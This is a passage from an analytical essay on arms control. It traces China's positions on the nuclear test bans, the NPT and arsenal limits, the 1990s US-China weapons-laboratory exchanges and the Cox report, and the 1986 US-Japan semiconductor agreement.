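In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He argued that the country needed a defence against small missile attacks by states such as North Korea. Russia, which had taken on the Soviet Union's obligations, had the same right to leave but far less money to build a missile defence, so the exit clause was much more useful to the United States.

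At Reykjavik in 1986, Gorbachev sought a promise that neither side would use the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause. Reagan offered one for ten years, which would have run out in 1996, so even the deal they nearly made would not have prevented the American withdrawal in 2002.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty did Russia little immediate harm, because the United States put only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, far too few to stop a Russian attack. But Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, and in 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a reply to the withdrawal. Russia's fear that American defences could stop its missiles may yet prove better founded, because in January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger shield, meant to stop missiles from any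 country.

The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia admitted that the missile existed but said its range was less than 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of having launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles as well as interceptors. NATO's members backed the American charge, which seems better supported than Russia's.

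The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, as its text provided. Inspections under a later treaty, New START, covered only long-range weapons. In January 2019 Russia displayed a launcher and a missile container in Moscow, but American officials stayed away, saying that seeing a stationary missile would not show how far it could fly. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

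## China and the nuclear treaties from 1963 to 2026

China took no part in the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and for almost three decades it also rejected the nuclear treaties that most other countries joined. It called the 1963 test ban a fraud and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty a way to protect a monopoly. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it still refuses to negotiate limits on the size of its arsenal.

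### The ban that allowed underground tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. On 31 July the Chinese government called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and said it was meant to consolidate the three powers' nuclear monopoly. China proposed that all governments meet to agree on destroying all nuclear weapons. Soviet diplomats had answered the Baruch Plan in much the same way in 1946, when the Soviet Union had no bomb.

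The 1963 test ban restricted the United States far less than it would have restricted China. The Americans already knew how to test underground, and they carried out about two thirds of their tests after the treaty. China had not yet tested a bomb, and it did not test underground until 1969. It eventually conducted 23 of its 45 tests in the atmosphere. If it had signed in 1963, it would have had to delay its first bomb or prepare a slower and more expensive test in a tunnel.

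Beijing also had a more specific grievance. The Soviet Union had promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb. It withdrew the promise in 1959, citing its talks with the Americans and the British on a test ban, so China lost that help four years before the treaty was signed.

Alarm in many countries about fallout from atmospheric tests was reason enough to want the Limited Test Ban Treaty, but President John F. Kennedy also hoped it would help stop the Chinese bomb. In July 1963 he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. The Chinese government exaggerated when it called the whole treaty a fraud, but it was right about part of the American motive.

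The three powers offered China nothing in return for its signature and could not force it to sign. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. In an April 2026 paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs still gave the old reason for building the bomb, which was that China had to "break the nuclear monopoly" and resist nuclear blackmail.

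### Five countries with weapons and the rest without

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.

| Subject | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
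| Nuclear weapons | May keep them, but must not pass them on | Must never acquire them |
| Inspection | Only of sites they volunteer | Of all their nuclear material in peaceful use |
| Civilian nuclear technology | Should help others to use it | Have a right to use it |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith, with no deadline | Same duty, but with no weapons to give up |

Countries without nuclear weapons complain that the two main promises in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are unequal. Inspectors can check whether Brazil or Japan is making a bomb, but it is hard to show that the United States has broken its promise to negotiate disarmament, because it can always say that the time is not yet right. India refused to join the treaty partly for this reason, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

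The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally ran for 25 years, so its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Countries without nuclear weapons used this as leverage to obtain a commitment to finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests by 1996. In return, they agreed to make the NPT permanent. After that, they could no longer threaten to let it lapse, though each could still leave on three months' notice.

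Later events support part of the complaint. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s, but mainly through American and Russian decisions and agreements outside the NPT. The two countries still have more than 5,000 warheads each. But a country without nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours promise not to build any. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The NPT benefits the five more than the other members, but it probably makes most of the others safer.

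China's long refusal to join the treaty, which it denounced as unequal, is odd because the terms favoured it. As a member it could have kept its bombs, gone on testing them and avoided most inspections. In the 1960s, however, Beijing presented itself as the defender of weaker countries against both superpowers, and it held that the superpowers would be weaker if more countries had the bomb. It joined only in March 1992, and has benefited from the unequal terms since. France had announced the year before that it would join, which would have left China as the only one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognised that was not a member. Beijing was also trying to end the isolation that followed its killing of protesters in 1989.

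### A complete test ban between 1,032 tests and 45

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans nuclear explosions everywhere, began in Geneva in January 1994, with Sha Zukang as China's chief negotiator. In *US can untie the nuclear knot* (2014), Sha counted 1,032 American tests, 210 French ones and 45 each by Britain and China. He concluded that the United States' real aim was to keep an overwhelming superiority in the number and quality of its weapons.

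A ban on all tests sets the same limit of zero for every country, but it also freezes what each can learn from explosions. Designers who cannot test rely on computer simulations, which they check against old tests. The United States had carried out about 23 times as many tests as China, so ten more would have added 22 per cent to China's record but only 1 per cent to the American one. The United States also had faster computers, and in the 1990s it began spending billions of dollars a year on computers, lasers and other equipment to maintain its warheads without explosions.

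These figures probably overstate the disadvantage, because knowledge does not grow in proportion to the number of tests. The hundredth test of a familiar design may add very little. A country that wants only a few reliable types of warhead needs far fewer tests than one that has developed dozens, and China's 45 may have been enough.

American opponents of the treaty feared the reverse of what Sha described. They argued that a ban would leave the United States unsure whether its own warheads would work, while other countries cheated with small, hidden explosions. In October 1999 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, which needed a two-thirds majority to pass. Party politics affected the result, but so many senators would probably not have voted against a treaty that plainly locked in American superiority.

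### Who may ask for an inspection

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the verification system as a network of monitoring stations, backed by consultations and on-site inspections. The stations detect shock waves in the ground and the sea, and sample the air for radioactive particles. All members receive the data, so a country without spy satellites gets the same evidence from the stations as the United States.

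The dispute was over what should happen when the evidence was unclear. The United States wanted any member to be able to request an inspection on the basis of its own intelligence, such as satellite images. China feared that the country with the best satellites would then decide whom to accuse, and could use the accusation to get inspectors into a sensitive site. It had recently faced a similar accusation, in 1993, when American officials claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, which found no such ingredients, but the United States refused to apologise.

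The two governments also disagreed about how the treaty's executive council should vote on inspections. Washington wanted an inspection to be easy to start, and at first proposed that it should go ahead unless the council voted to stop it. Beijing wanted two thirds of the council, or 34 of its 51 members, to approve it first. They settled on 30 votes. A treaty member requesting an inspection could also use its own technical intelligence, provided it had collected the information in line with international law, which ruled out reports from spies.

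Zou Yunhua's *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (Stanford University, 1998) identifies the abuse of inspections as one of two issues on which China held out late in the talks. Coe and Vaynman describe the same worry. China's answer was to make inspections harder to start. The INF Treaty had instead restricted inspectors to listed places, but a test ban cannot do this because a cheater would test somewhere else.

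Remote monitoring has since made the dispute less important. In a comment published in Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), Tibor Tóth, then head of the commission preparing the treaty's verification system, reported that 20 stations had detected North Korea's small test in 2006, when only 60 per cent of the network was finished. The stations may still miss explosions that are very small or well muffled in a large cavern, or mistake them for something else.

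China also wanted to exempt nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as digging canals. Other governments objected that nobody could tell such an explosion from a weapons test. China gave up the exemption in June 1996 in exchange for a promise to reconsider it after ten years.

### The clause that kept the ban from taking effect

Zou's other late sticking point was China's demand that every country capable of testing ratify the treaty before it entered into force. If China accepted the ban and India stayed out, India could build and test a modern arsenal next door, and China would be unable to respond. The final treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries.

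That protected China but gave each of the 44 a veto. India declared that it would not sign, and both it and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India had proposed that ratification by any 65 countries should be enough to bring the ban into force, as in the treaty banning chemical weapons. The article argues that China's stubbornness deserves more of the blame than it has received. Russia and Britain also supported the strict rule, but the charge seems fair, because a ban that took effect without India would still have bound most of the countries that might test.

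The clause now protects China from the United States as well as from India. Sha wrote that he firmly believed China would ratify if the United States did. China's official position is that the government will "continue to promote the ratification" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2010). SLDinfo's *CTBT Holdouts* points out that the National People's Congress, China's parliament, normally approves whatever national security laws the government puts before it. The delay is therefore almost certainly the government's choice, and the most likely reason is that it is waiting for the United States to ratify.

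Neither China nor the United States has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. Since the treaty has never entered into force, nobody can order an on-site inspection under it. The United States now accuses China of resuming nuclear tests, which China denies. If the treaty were in force, an inspection could give either country evidence for its claim.

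### Why China signed in 1996

Outside pressure is the simplest explanation for why China stopped testing. By late 1995 every other declared nuclear power had stopped or announced when it would, and Japan had suspended part of its aid to China over the tests. The suspension is weak evidence, because Japan cut grants but not its much larger loans. China also tested twice more in the summer of 1996, and it would probably have stopped sooner if Japanese money had been decisive.

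Another explanation is that China signed when it had finished the tests it needed. On 5 October 1993 it promised to work for a treaty by 1996 and set off a nuclear explosion the same day. It tested twice in each of the next three years, announced a moratorium immediately after the last test, on 29 July 1996, and signed the treaty eight weeks later. *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion article in The Japan Times, argues that China must have expected a technical breakthrough that would let it do without tests, but admits that the nature of this breakthrough was unclear.

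The schedule of tests suggests that China was working to a deadline. Arnett, writing for the Swedish peace institute SIPRI soon after the signing, also observed that improving missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than improving warheads. A test ban did not affect missiles, so it left China free to do most of what it wanted. This is consistent with Zou's account that China had established an effective force for self-defence and would keep its weapons safe and reliable without testing.

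But a country that had finished one set of tests could still want another ten years later, and India's refusal showed that staying out was possible. In *Social States*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston therefore looked for social reasons. He studied how taking part in international institutions can lead a state to cooperate against its material interests, whether by copying other members, responding to praise and shame, or being persuaded that cooperation is right. He found that China signed the test ban mainly because of praise and shame. It wanted other countries to see it as a responsible major power, and refusing would have made it the country that wrecked a treaty most of the world supported.

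There is less evidence that persuasion led China to sign the test ban. By the 1990s China had trained a generation of arms control specialists, who could explain to their own government how a ban might serve China. It is much harder to establish whether they changed what its leaders believed. Zou lists peace, economic development and "the trend of the modern world" among the reasons for signing, but an official account would give noble reasons in any case.

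China's concern for its image and the completion of its tests together explain its decision to sign better than either does alone. Because it had finished its tests, China could sign without giving up much, and refusing would have hurt its reputation. Its later conduct also fits this explanation. It gained most of the credit by signing and ending its tests, and has withheld ratification while the United States has also done so. If the Americans are right that China has since tested in secret, concern for its image has at least led it to hide the tests.

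China's negotiators had feared that the test ban would hold the country back. In his 1996 article *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, Johnston judged that China could already enlarge its nuclear force two to three times with the technology it had. The force has since grown by more than that, without any test that China acknowledges. The United States has kept its lead in test data, but this has not stopped China from building what it wanted.

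### Eight warheads to one

China refuses limits on its arsenal on the grounds that the US and Russian arsenals are much larger. The Arms Control Association put China's total at about 620 warheads in July 2026, according to Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*. The United States has about 5,000, including retired ones, or about eight for each Chinese warhead. On 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said it was unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

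In 2020, during Trump's first term, American officials invited China to join their talks with Russia. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, replied that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this would not happen. China has also asked for a smaller first step. Before the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Trump said this would be hard for him to do. By Mint's figures, the cut would still leave the United States with 3,000 warheads to China's 620, a ratio of almost five to one.

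The Chinese argument is sound against a freeze, which would make the eight-to-one ratio permanent, but much weaker against an equal ceiling set above China's present level. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would be unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loaded every launcher it has. China could accept that limit without giving anything up. American critics could then object that the ceiling constrained everyone except China, which was building fastest.

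Washington objects to the growth of China's arsenal. Lewis (2004), in *The Minimum Means of Reprisal*, counted about 80 deployed Chinese warheads and called China's pattern of deployment the most restrained of the five nuclear-weapon states. That figure leaves out stored warheads, so it cannot be compared directly with 620, but the arsenal has clearly grown a great deal. An American official told CNN that China uses the difference in size to avoid any limits until it has caught up. If China does catch up, it will lose that reason for refusing limits, but it may also no longer have a reason to want a deal.

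China accepted the test ban, which applied equally to every country, after it had completed the tests it wanted. It has never accepted a limit that would hold its arsenal below an American one, as Japan did for its navy in 1922. Some Americans have concluded that China does not want limits at all, though the test ban is evidence against that. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Elbridge Colby, who held a Pentagon post early in Trump's first term, calling the Chinese "uninterested" in the risk-reduction measures that Washington and Moscow developed.

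Secrecy also matters more to a country with few weapons. An enemy that knew where all of them were might hope to destroy them in a first strike. China says it is as open about its nuclear weapons as its security allows, which in the past has been very little. It could more easily accept having its launchers counted by satellite, as in SALT, than providing a full list of its warheads and their locations. A larger arsenal should make openness less dangerous for China, though it may also make China feel less need for an agreement.

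### Talks that stopped over Taiwan

American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear build-up and for practical steps to reduce the risk of war. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, the talks reportedly made little progress. In July 2024 China suspended them, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island it claims.

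China was able to use linkage despite its smaller arsenal because Washington wanted the talks more than Beijing did. China lost almost nothing by suspending them, since American officials had been asking for information and offering little in return. Some nuclear diplomacy continued, and Biden and Xi made their pledge on AI and nuclear weapons four months later. But Beijing could suspend the AI dialogue too, over Taiwan as easily as over chips or tariffs.

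### The end of New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no binding limits on American and Russian long-range weapons for the first time in decades. It had allowed each side 700 missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty ended, but the two governments never reached an agreement on the offer.

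The growth of China's nuclear arsenal was one reason the Trump administration wanted a broader treaty. The existing limit made sense when only Russia could match the American force, but American planners were less comfortable with it once they had to consider two large opponents. Russia wanted Britain and France included in any wider talks, as the Soviet Union had in the 1980s.

New START benefited China without binding it, because the treaty limited the number of deployed American warheads however many China built. Now that it has lapsed, the United States can put stored warheads back on missiles that aren't fully loaded. Refusing three-way talks has therefore become riskier for China, although Washington might have let the treaty lapse even if China had agreed to them.

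### What the three presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first meeting of its kind. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints their joint statement, which has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The presidents reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date or agenda for the dialogue and did not commit to negotiating limits.

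The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any arms control. The omission is weak evidence that China's position has shifted, because his spokeswoman had called disarmament talks impossible five weeks earlier, and Xi, as host, had reason to avoid an old dispute if he wanted a friendly summit. China's agreement to a three-way nuclear dialogue is a clearer change, since it had previously discussed nuclear risks with both countries only in a group that also included Britain and France.

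Talks on nuclear risks are easier for China than talks on weapons numbers because they do not fix any country's rank. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China, and China voluntarily warned the United States before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. Xi also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, but the presidents did not include one in their declaration.

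American and Chinese officials have also talked informally about visiting each other's nuclear sites. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report from October 2026, quotes a source who said that the Chinese raised the idea first. The talks covered the American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the United States was open to including test sites. A single visit could not prove that China had never tested in secret, but instruments left at both countries' test sites might reassure each side about future tests. The declaration does not mention the visits. Weapons scientists from the two countries toured each other's laboratories in the 1990s.

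## American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994 to 1999

In the second half of the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on guarding nuclear material, monitoring a test ban and controlling nuclear exports. The United States proposed the programme and excluded weapon design from it. The programme stopped in 1999, after a committee of Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China had objected to earlier nuclear treaties as the weaker party, but this time Americans feared that the other side was benefiting, although they led in almost everything the laboratories discussed.

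### From private visits to a programme

Americans had visited Chinese weapons sites well before the programme began. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. He took home rocks for Los Alamos to analyse, according to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, a memoir by a later director (Hecker, 2026). Five more Americans went to Lop Nur in 1990, three of them connected with intelligence analysis. Visitors' knowledge of the depth and geology of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. When Chinese weapons scientists asked in 1994 to see the Nevada test site in return, the US Department of Energy, which owns the laboratories, refused.

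Hecker went to China twice that year and found security at a civilian nuclear institute lax or non-existent. He wanted a broad programme, including basic science and weapons safety, but the State Department allowed only arms control and efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading. It wanted contact because it suspected China of supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme and hoped China would accept a complete test ban.

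The American laboratories were Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, and the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy also took part. The agenda followed American priorities more than Chinese ones. The academy was more interested in basic science, and Hu Side, who headed it, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on guarding nuclear material and related subjects.

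The Americans expected the Chinese to use the meetings for spying. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique by scholars working with Stanford University, describes the precautions. A group from several departments and the White House approved every topic. Chinese visitors entered no classified areas except the director's office. Americans travelling to China brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence officers questioned them when they returned. At its peak the programme paid for the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory, and no money went to China.

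### A storeroom outside Beijing

| Subject | Joint work | Next step planned |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding and accounting for nuclear material | Demonstration near Beijing, July 1998 | Use of one technique at a Chinese fuel plant |
| Export control | Workshop in Beijing, August 1997 | A second workshop |
| Test-ban verification | Comparing models used to trace airborne particles to their source, from June 1997 | Joint work on seismic monitoring |

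The demonstration, which opened on 21 July 1998, was the programme's main achievement. The scientists fitted out a vault-like room holding real nuclear material at the China Institute of Atomic Energy. According to Prindle (1998), a Sandia manager, in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, the Chinese provided the room, the material and the instruments for measuring it, while the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Sensors can detect an intruder, and regular measurements can reveal that an employee has been removing small amounts of material.

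A government worried about relative gains could accept this exchange fairly easily. Stolen Chinese plutonium could threaten American cities as well as Chinese ones, and better security for plutonium does not improve warheads. Some of the AI testing methods that the two governments may exchange also reduce a shared danger without making the other side's systems more powerful.

The two sides found it harder to cooperate on verification. In 1996 the Americans proposed jointly analysing seismic signals from mining blasts, so that monitoring stations would not mistake them for nuclear tests. The Chinese institute that had run the country's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. The fear was reasonable, because anyone who knows how a blast of known size registers at a distant station can better judge an older signal from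 the same area. The proposal therefore raised Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, even though it concerned only mining blasts.

The export-control workshop gave both sides something they wanted. American scientists explained how they advised their government on which goods to control, and 18 Chinese weapons scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan, to attend. China issued new rules on nuclear exports the same week. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear complex.

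### The request for coded locks

The programme left out the safety of the weapons themselves, although Chinese scientists had raised it before. Agnew said that his hosts at Lop Nur asked for help with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a weapon. He passed the request to Washington, but Department of Energy officials refused, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

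The evidence for the request is mainly Agnew's recollection in an oral history interview that Hecker cites. Agnew had no obvious reason to invent it, and the Chinese showed interest in weapon safety again in 1994. But he had gone to Lop Nur as a private citizen, and Hecker mentions no formal request from the Chinese government. It seems likely that Chinese weapons scientists asked and American officials refused, but the request probably wasn't an official proposal from Beijing.

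The legal reason for refusing looks weak, because a lock is not a weapon and the treaty's ban on helping other countries make weapons does not apply to helping the five recognised nuclear powers, which include China. American secrecy law was probably a more serious obstacle.

There were also military reasons to hesitate. A government that fears a rogue officer might launch a missile may keep its warheads in a guarded store, away from the missiles. With coded locks, it could put the warheads on missiles and send them out on trucks or submarines, ready to fire within minutes. The risk of an unauthorised launch might fall while the force became more threatening to an enemy.

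Sharing lock technology could also expose each country's secrets to the other. A lock has to be built deep into a weapon to be hard to bypass, so an American engineer advising on one would need to know how the Chinese warhead worked. Chinese engineers would learn how American locks worked, and perhaps how to defeat them. They would also have to trust that an American device contained no hidden way to disable their weapons. Washington could have reduced these problems by explaining the principle and leaving China to design its own locks.

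Chinese nuclear tests in the 1990s showed how closely safety and military capability can be connected. In October 1994 Hecker's hosts in Mianyang told him that China needed a few more tests before the coming ban, to make its weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week without telling him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the tests Hecker cites, found that this test was meant to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China did not claim to have demonstrated explosives that are less likely to go off by accident until its last test, in July 1996. Any American who helped with warhead safety in those years could not have been sure what else China would use the help for.

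The Department of Energy's refusal to share the locks was not strictly leverage, because it asked for nothing in exchange. China could still have seen the refusal as an attempt to keep its weapons less usable, especially as the United States was more willing to discuss the subject with Russia. According to *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (Pregenzer, 2011), a US–Russian agreement on the safety and security of warheads ran from 1994 to 2005. The comparison is not quite fair to the United States, since Russia was a nuclear equal with far less to learn. But a weaker party would resent the difference in treatment for that same reason, because the United States was least willing to help the country that had the most to gain from help with safety.

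### How the programme stopped

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a document showing that China had information about the W-88, a warhead carried by American submarine missiles. Officials suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. In June 1998 Congress set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the laboratories. Its five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously adopted a classified report on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service.

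The White House released some of the Cox report's conclusions in January 1999. The next month, Chinese agencies told the American organisers that work on test-ban verification would have to wait for a better time, and they later cancelled other activities. In March *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. The public version of the report followed in May. China formally broke off the contacts because of the American accusations, and Congress and American agencies then discouraged any attempt to renew them.

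Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying. They persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker rejects the claim that spying at Los Alamos was proven, but thinks the single count understated Lee's "egregious" security breaches.

### What the Cox report showed about the exchanges

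The Cox Committee alleged that China had stolen design information on every thermonuclear warhead then deployed on American ballistic missiles. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel could not tell how much China had gained from spying and how much from published material, scientific contacts and its own research. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. So there is good evidence that some spying took place, but much less evidence that it reached the scale the committee alleged.

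The case against the exchanges was weaker still. *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's warning that visits let Chinese scientists meet American weapons scientists outside official sessions and made those Americans easier to target. The committee described an opportunity to spy but identified no secret that had passed through the programme. In *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky compared the restrictions that followed to closing the door of a stable "from which no horse has been stolen".

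The dates also help clear the programme. The two sides held their first joint workshops in 1996, a year after the informant came forward, so they cannot have been the source of the W-88 information. The visits of the 1980s had no such narrow agenda and are harder to rule out.

The Stanford critics had an interest in the dispute. Di Capua, who wrote their chapter on the exchanges, handled Chinese affairs at Livermore, and their editor, Michael May, had once directed the laboratory. They also overstated the committee's charge. Johnston and colleagues wrote that the committee had called the exchanges a "pipeline" for secrets, which is stronger than anything in the passages Di Capua quotes. Cox's office published a rebuttal, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists beside the critique. The committee did make one fair complaint, that the government had never properly weighed the risks of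 its laboratory exchanges against the benefits.

Hecker's memoir suggests that contact may have helped China more subtly, by showing its scientists how American laboratories trained people and used experiments to check computer models. He thinks that Chinese visitors cared more about how the laboratories worked than about particular secrets. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines and opened its own graduate school. Classification could not have prevented this kind of learning. However, Chinese scientists could also learn the same things at American universities and from published work, so the small programme of the 1990s probably added little.

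Ending the exchanges did not isolate China, whose weapons academy had begun working with Russian weapons institutes in the early 1990s and still works with them. Hecker found that this work focused on weapons-related science rather than on guarding nuclear material. China later built modern laboratories and a much larger arsenal, while the United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the people and institutions responsible. On the public evidence, the Americans were right to fear Chinese spying but probably wrong to treat the exchanges as an important cause of it.

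### What resumed without the weapons scientists

In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the American agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, a senior figure in the Chinese weapons programme, wanted the letter to state that the earlier exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get his colleagues to agree that the exchanges had been legal, but could not get the Bush administration to put in writing that the United States had benefited from them.

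Qian's conditions were partly about personal honour. Hu told Hecker that the Cox report had been widely believed in China, where the public knew little about the weapons programme. Some of the scientists who had built the country's bombs found that even friends and relatives thought the work was copied. Chinese officials risked looking like thieves if they resumed work without an American admission of mutual benefit, which could make American officials look naive.

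Cooperation therefore resumed mainly with civilian agencies. The two countries held another joint demonstration in Beijing in 2005 and improved the protection of radioactive material near the 2008 Olympic venues. They also worked on detecting nuclear material in shipping containers at Shanghai and Hong Kong. In 2014 Zhang proposed reviving the laboratory exchanges, starting with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

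The largest result was a nuclear security centre in Beijing. The two governments agreed in January 2011 to set it up, and it opened on 18 March 2016. It trains people from China and the wider region to protect and account for nuclear material. Pregenzer, a Sandia scientist, wrote during the planning that its test facilities would largely follow Sandia's. She also suggested that the centre could help protect military material, since the same principles apply.

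The weapons academy took little part. Hecker believes better practices reached its sites through the China Institute of Atomic Energy, but he acknowledges that Americans cannot tell how many the academy adopted, because they lost direct contact with it in 1999.

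## Trade deals under tariff threat: Japan in 1986, China in 2020

The United States made two trade agreements that it could enforce by itself, one with Japan in 1986 over computer chips and one with China in January 2020 over trade in general. Both followed American tariffs or the threat of them. If the other country did not meet its commitments, the United States could put tariffs on its goods without first persuading a court. Japan had no comparable threat. China had a modest one in 2020 and a much more serious one by 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earths.

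### The chip cases of 1985

By the mid-1980s Japanese companies dominated the market for DRAMs, the memory chips that hold the data a computer is working on. Irwin (1996) reports in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* that the American share of this market fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while Japan's rose from under 30 per cent to about 75 per cent. Japan was therefore stronger in the disputed product, and the United States drew its leverage from the size of its home market.

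In 1985 computer sales slumped and the memory-chip market shrank by 60 per cent. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies that kept making DRAMs, a kind of memory chip, to sell to others. In June Micron, a small Idaho company, accused Japanese producers of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In September Intel and two other companies brought a similar case over another kind of memory chip. In December the Commerce Department took the unusual step of opening its own case, on the newer generations of DRAMs. Irwin attributes only a quarter of the American companies' lost revenue that year to lost market share and the rest to weak demand, and Japanese companies were losing money too. The early rulings still favoured the Americans.

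The American chip industry also complained that Japan's market was closed, and filed a petition under Section 301, a law that lets the US government retaliate against unfair trade practices. Its main evidence was market shares for 1984, when American companies made 83 per cent of chip sales in the United States, 55 per cent in Europe and 47 per cent in other foreign markets, but only 11 per cent in Japan. Irwin points out that the figures also fit an innocent explanation, that each country's producers dominated at home and competed on fairly equal terms elsewhere. Japan had lifted most of its formal barriers in 1975, but its big electronics companies made many of their own chips and bought others from long-standing partners.

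Almost nobody except Micron wanted the anti-dumping duties to take effect. They would have raised chip prices only in the United States, hurting American computer makers without increasing American chip sales in other countries. Japan resisted the American terms on foreign sales and market access, but gave in when the duties were about to become automatic.

### An expectation of 20 per cent

Under the agreement, the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter, and Japan promised to prevent dumping in other countries as well. A secret side letter covered Japan's own market. In the letter, reproduced in The World and Japan's *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), the Japanese government recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the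 Japanese market in five years, and considered "that this can be realized". The letter added that the result would depend on competition, the efforts of buyers and sellers, and both governments. The American industry read this as a promise, though Japan could read it as a forecast.

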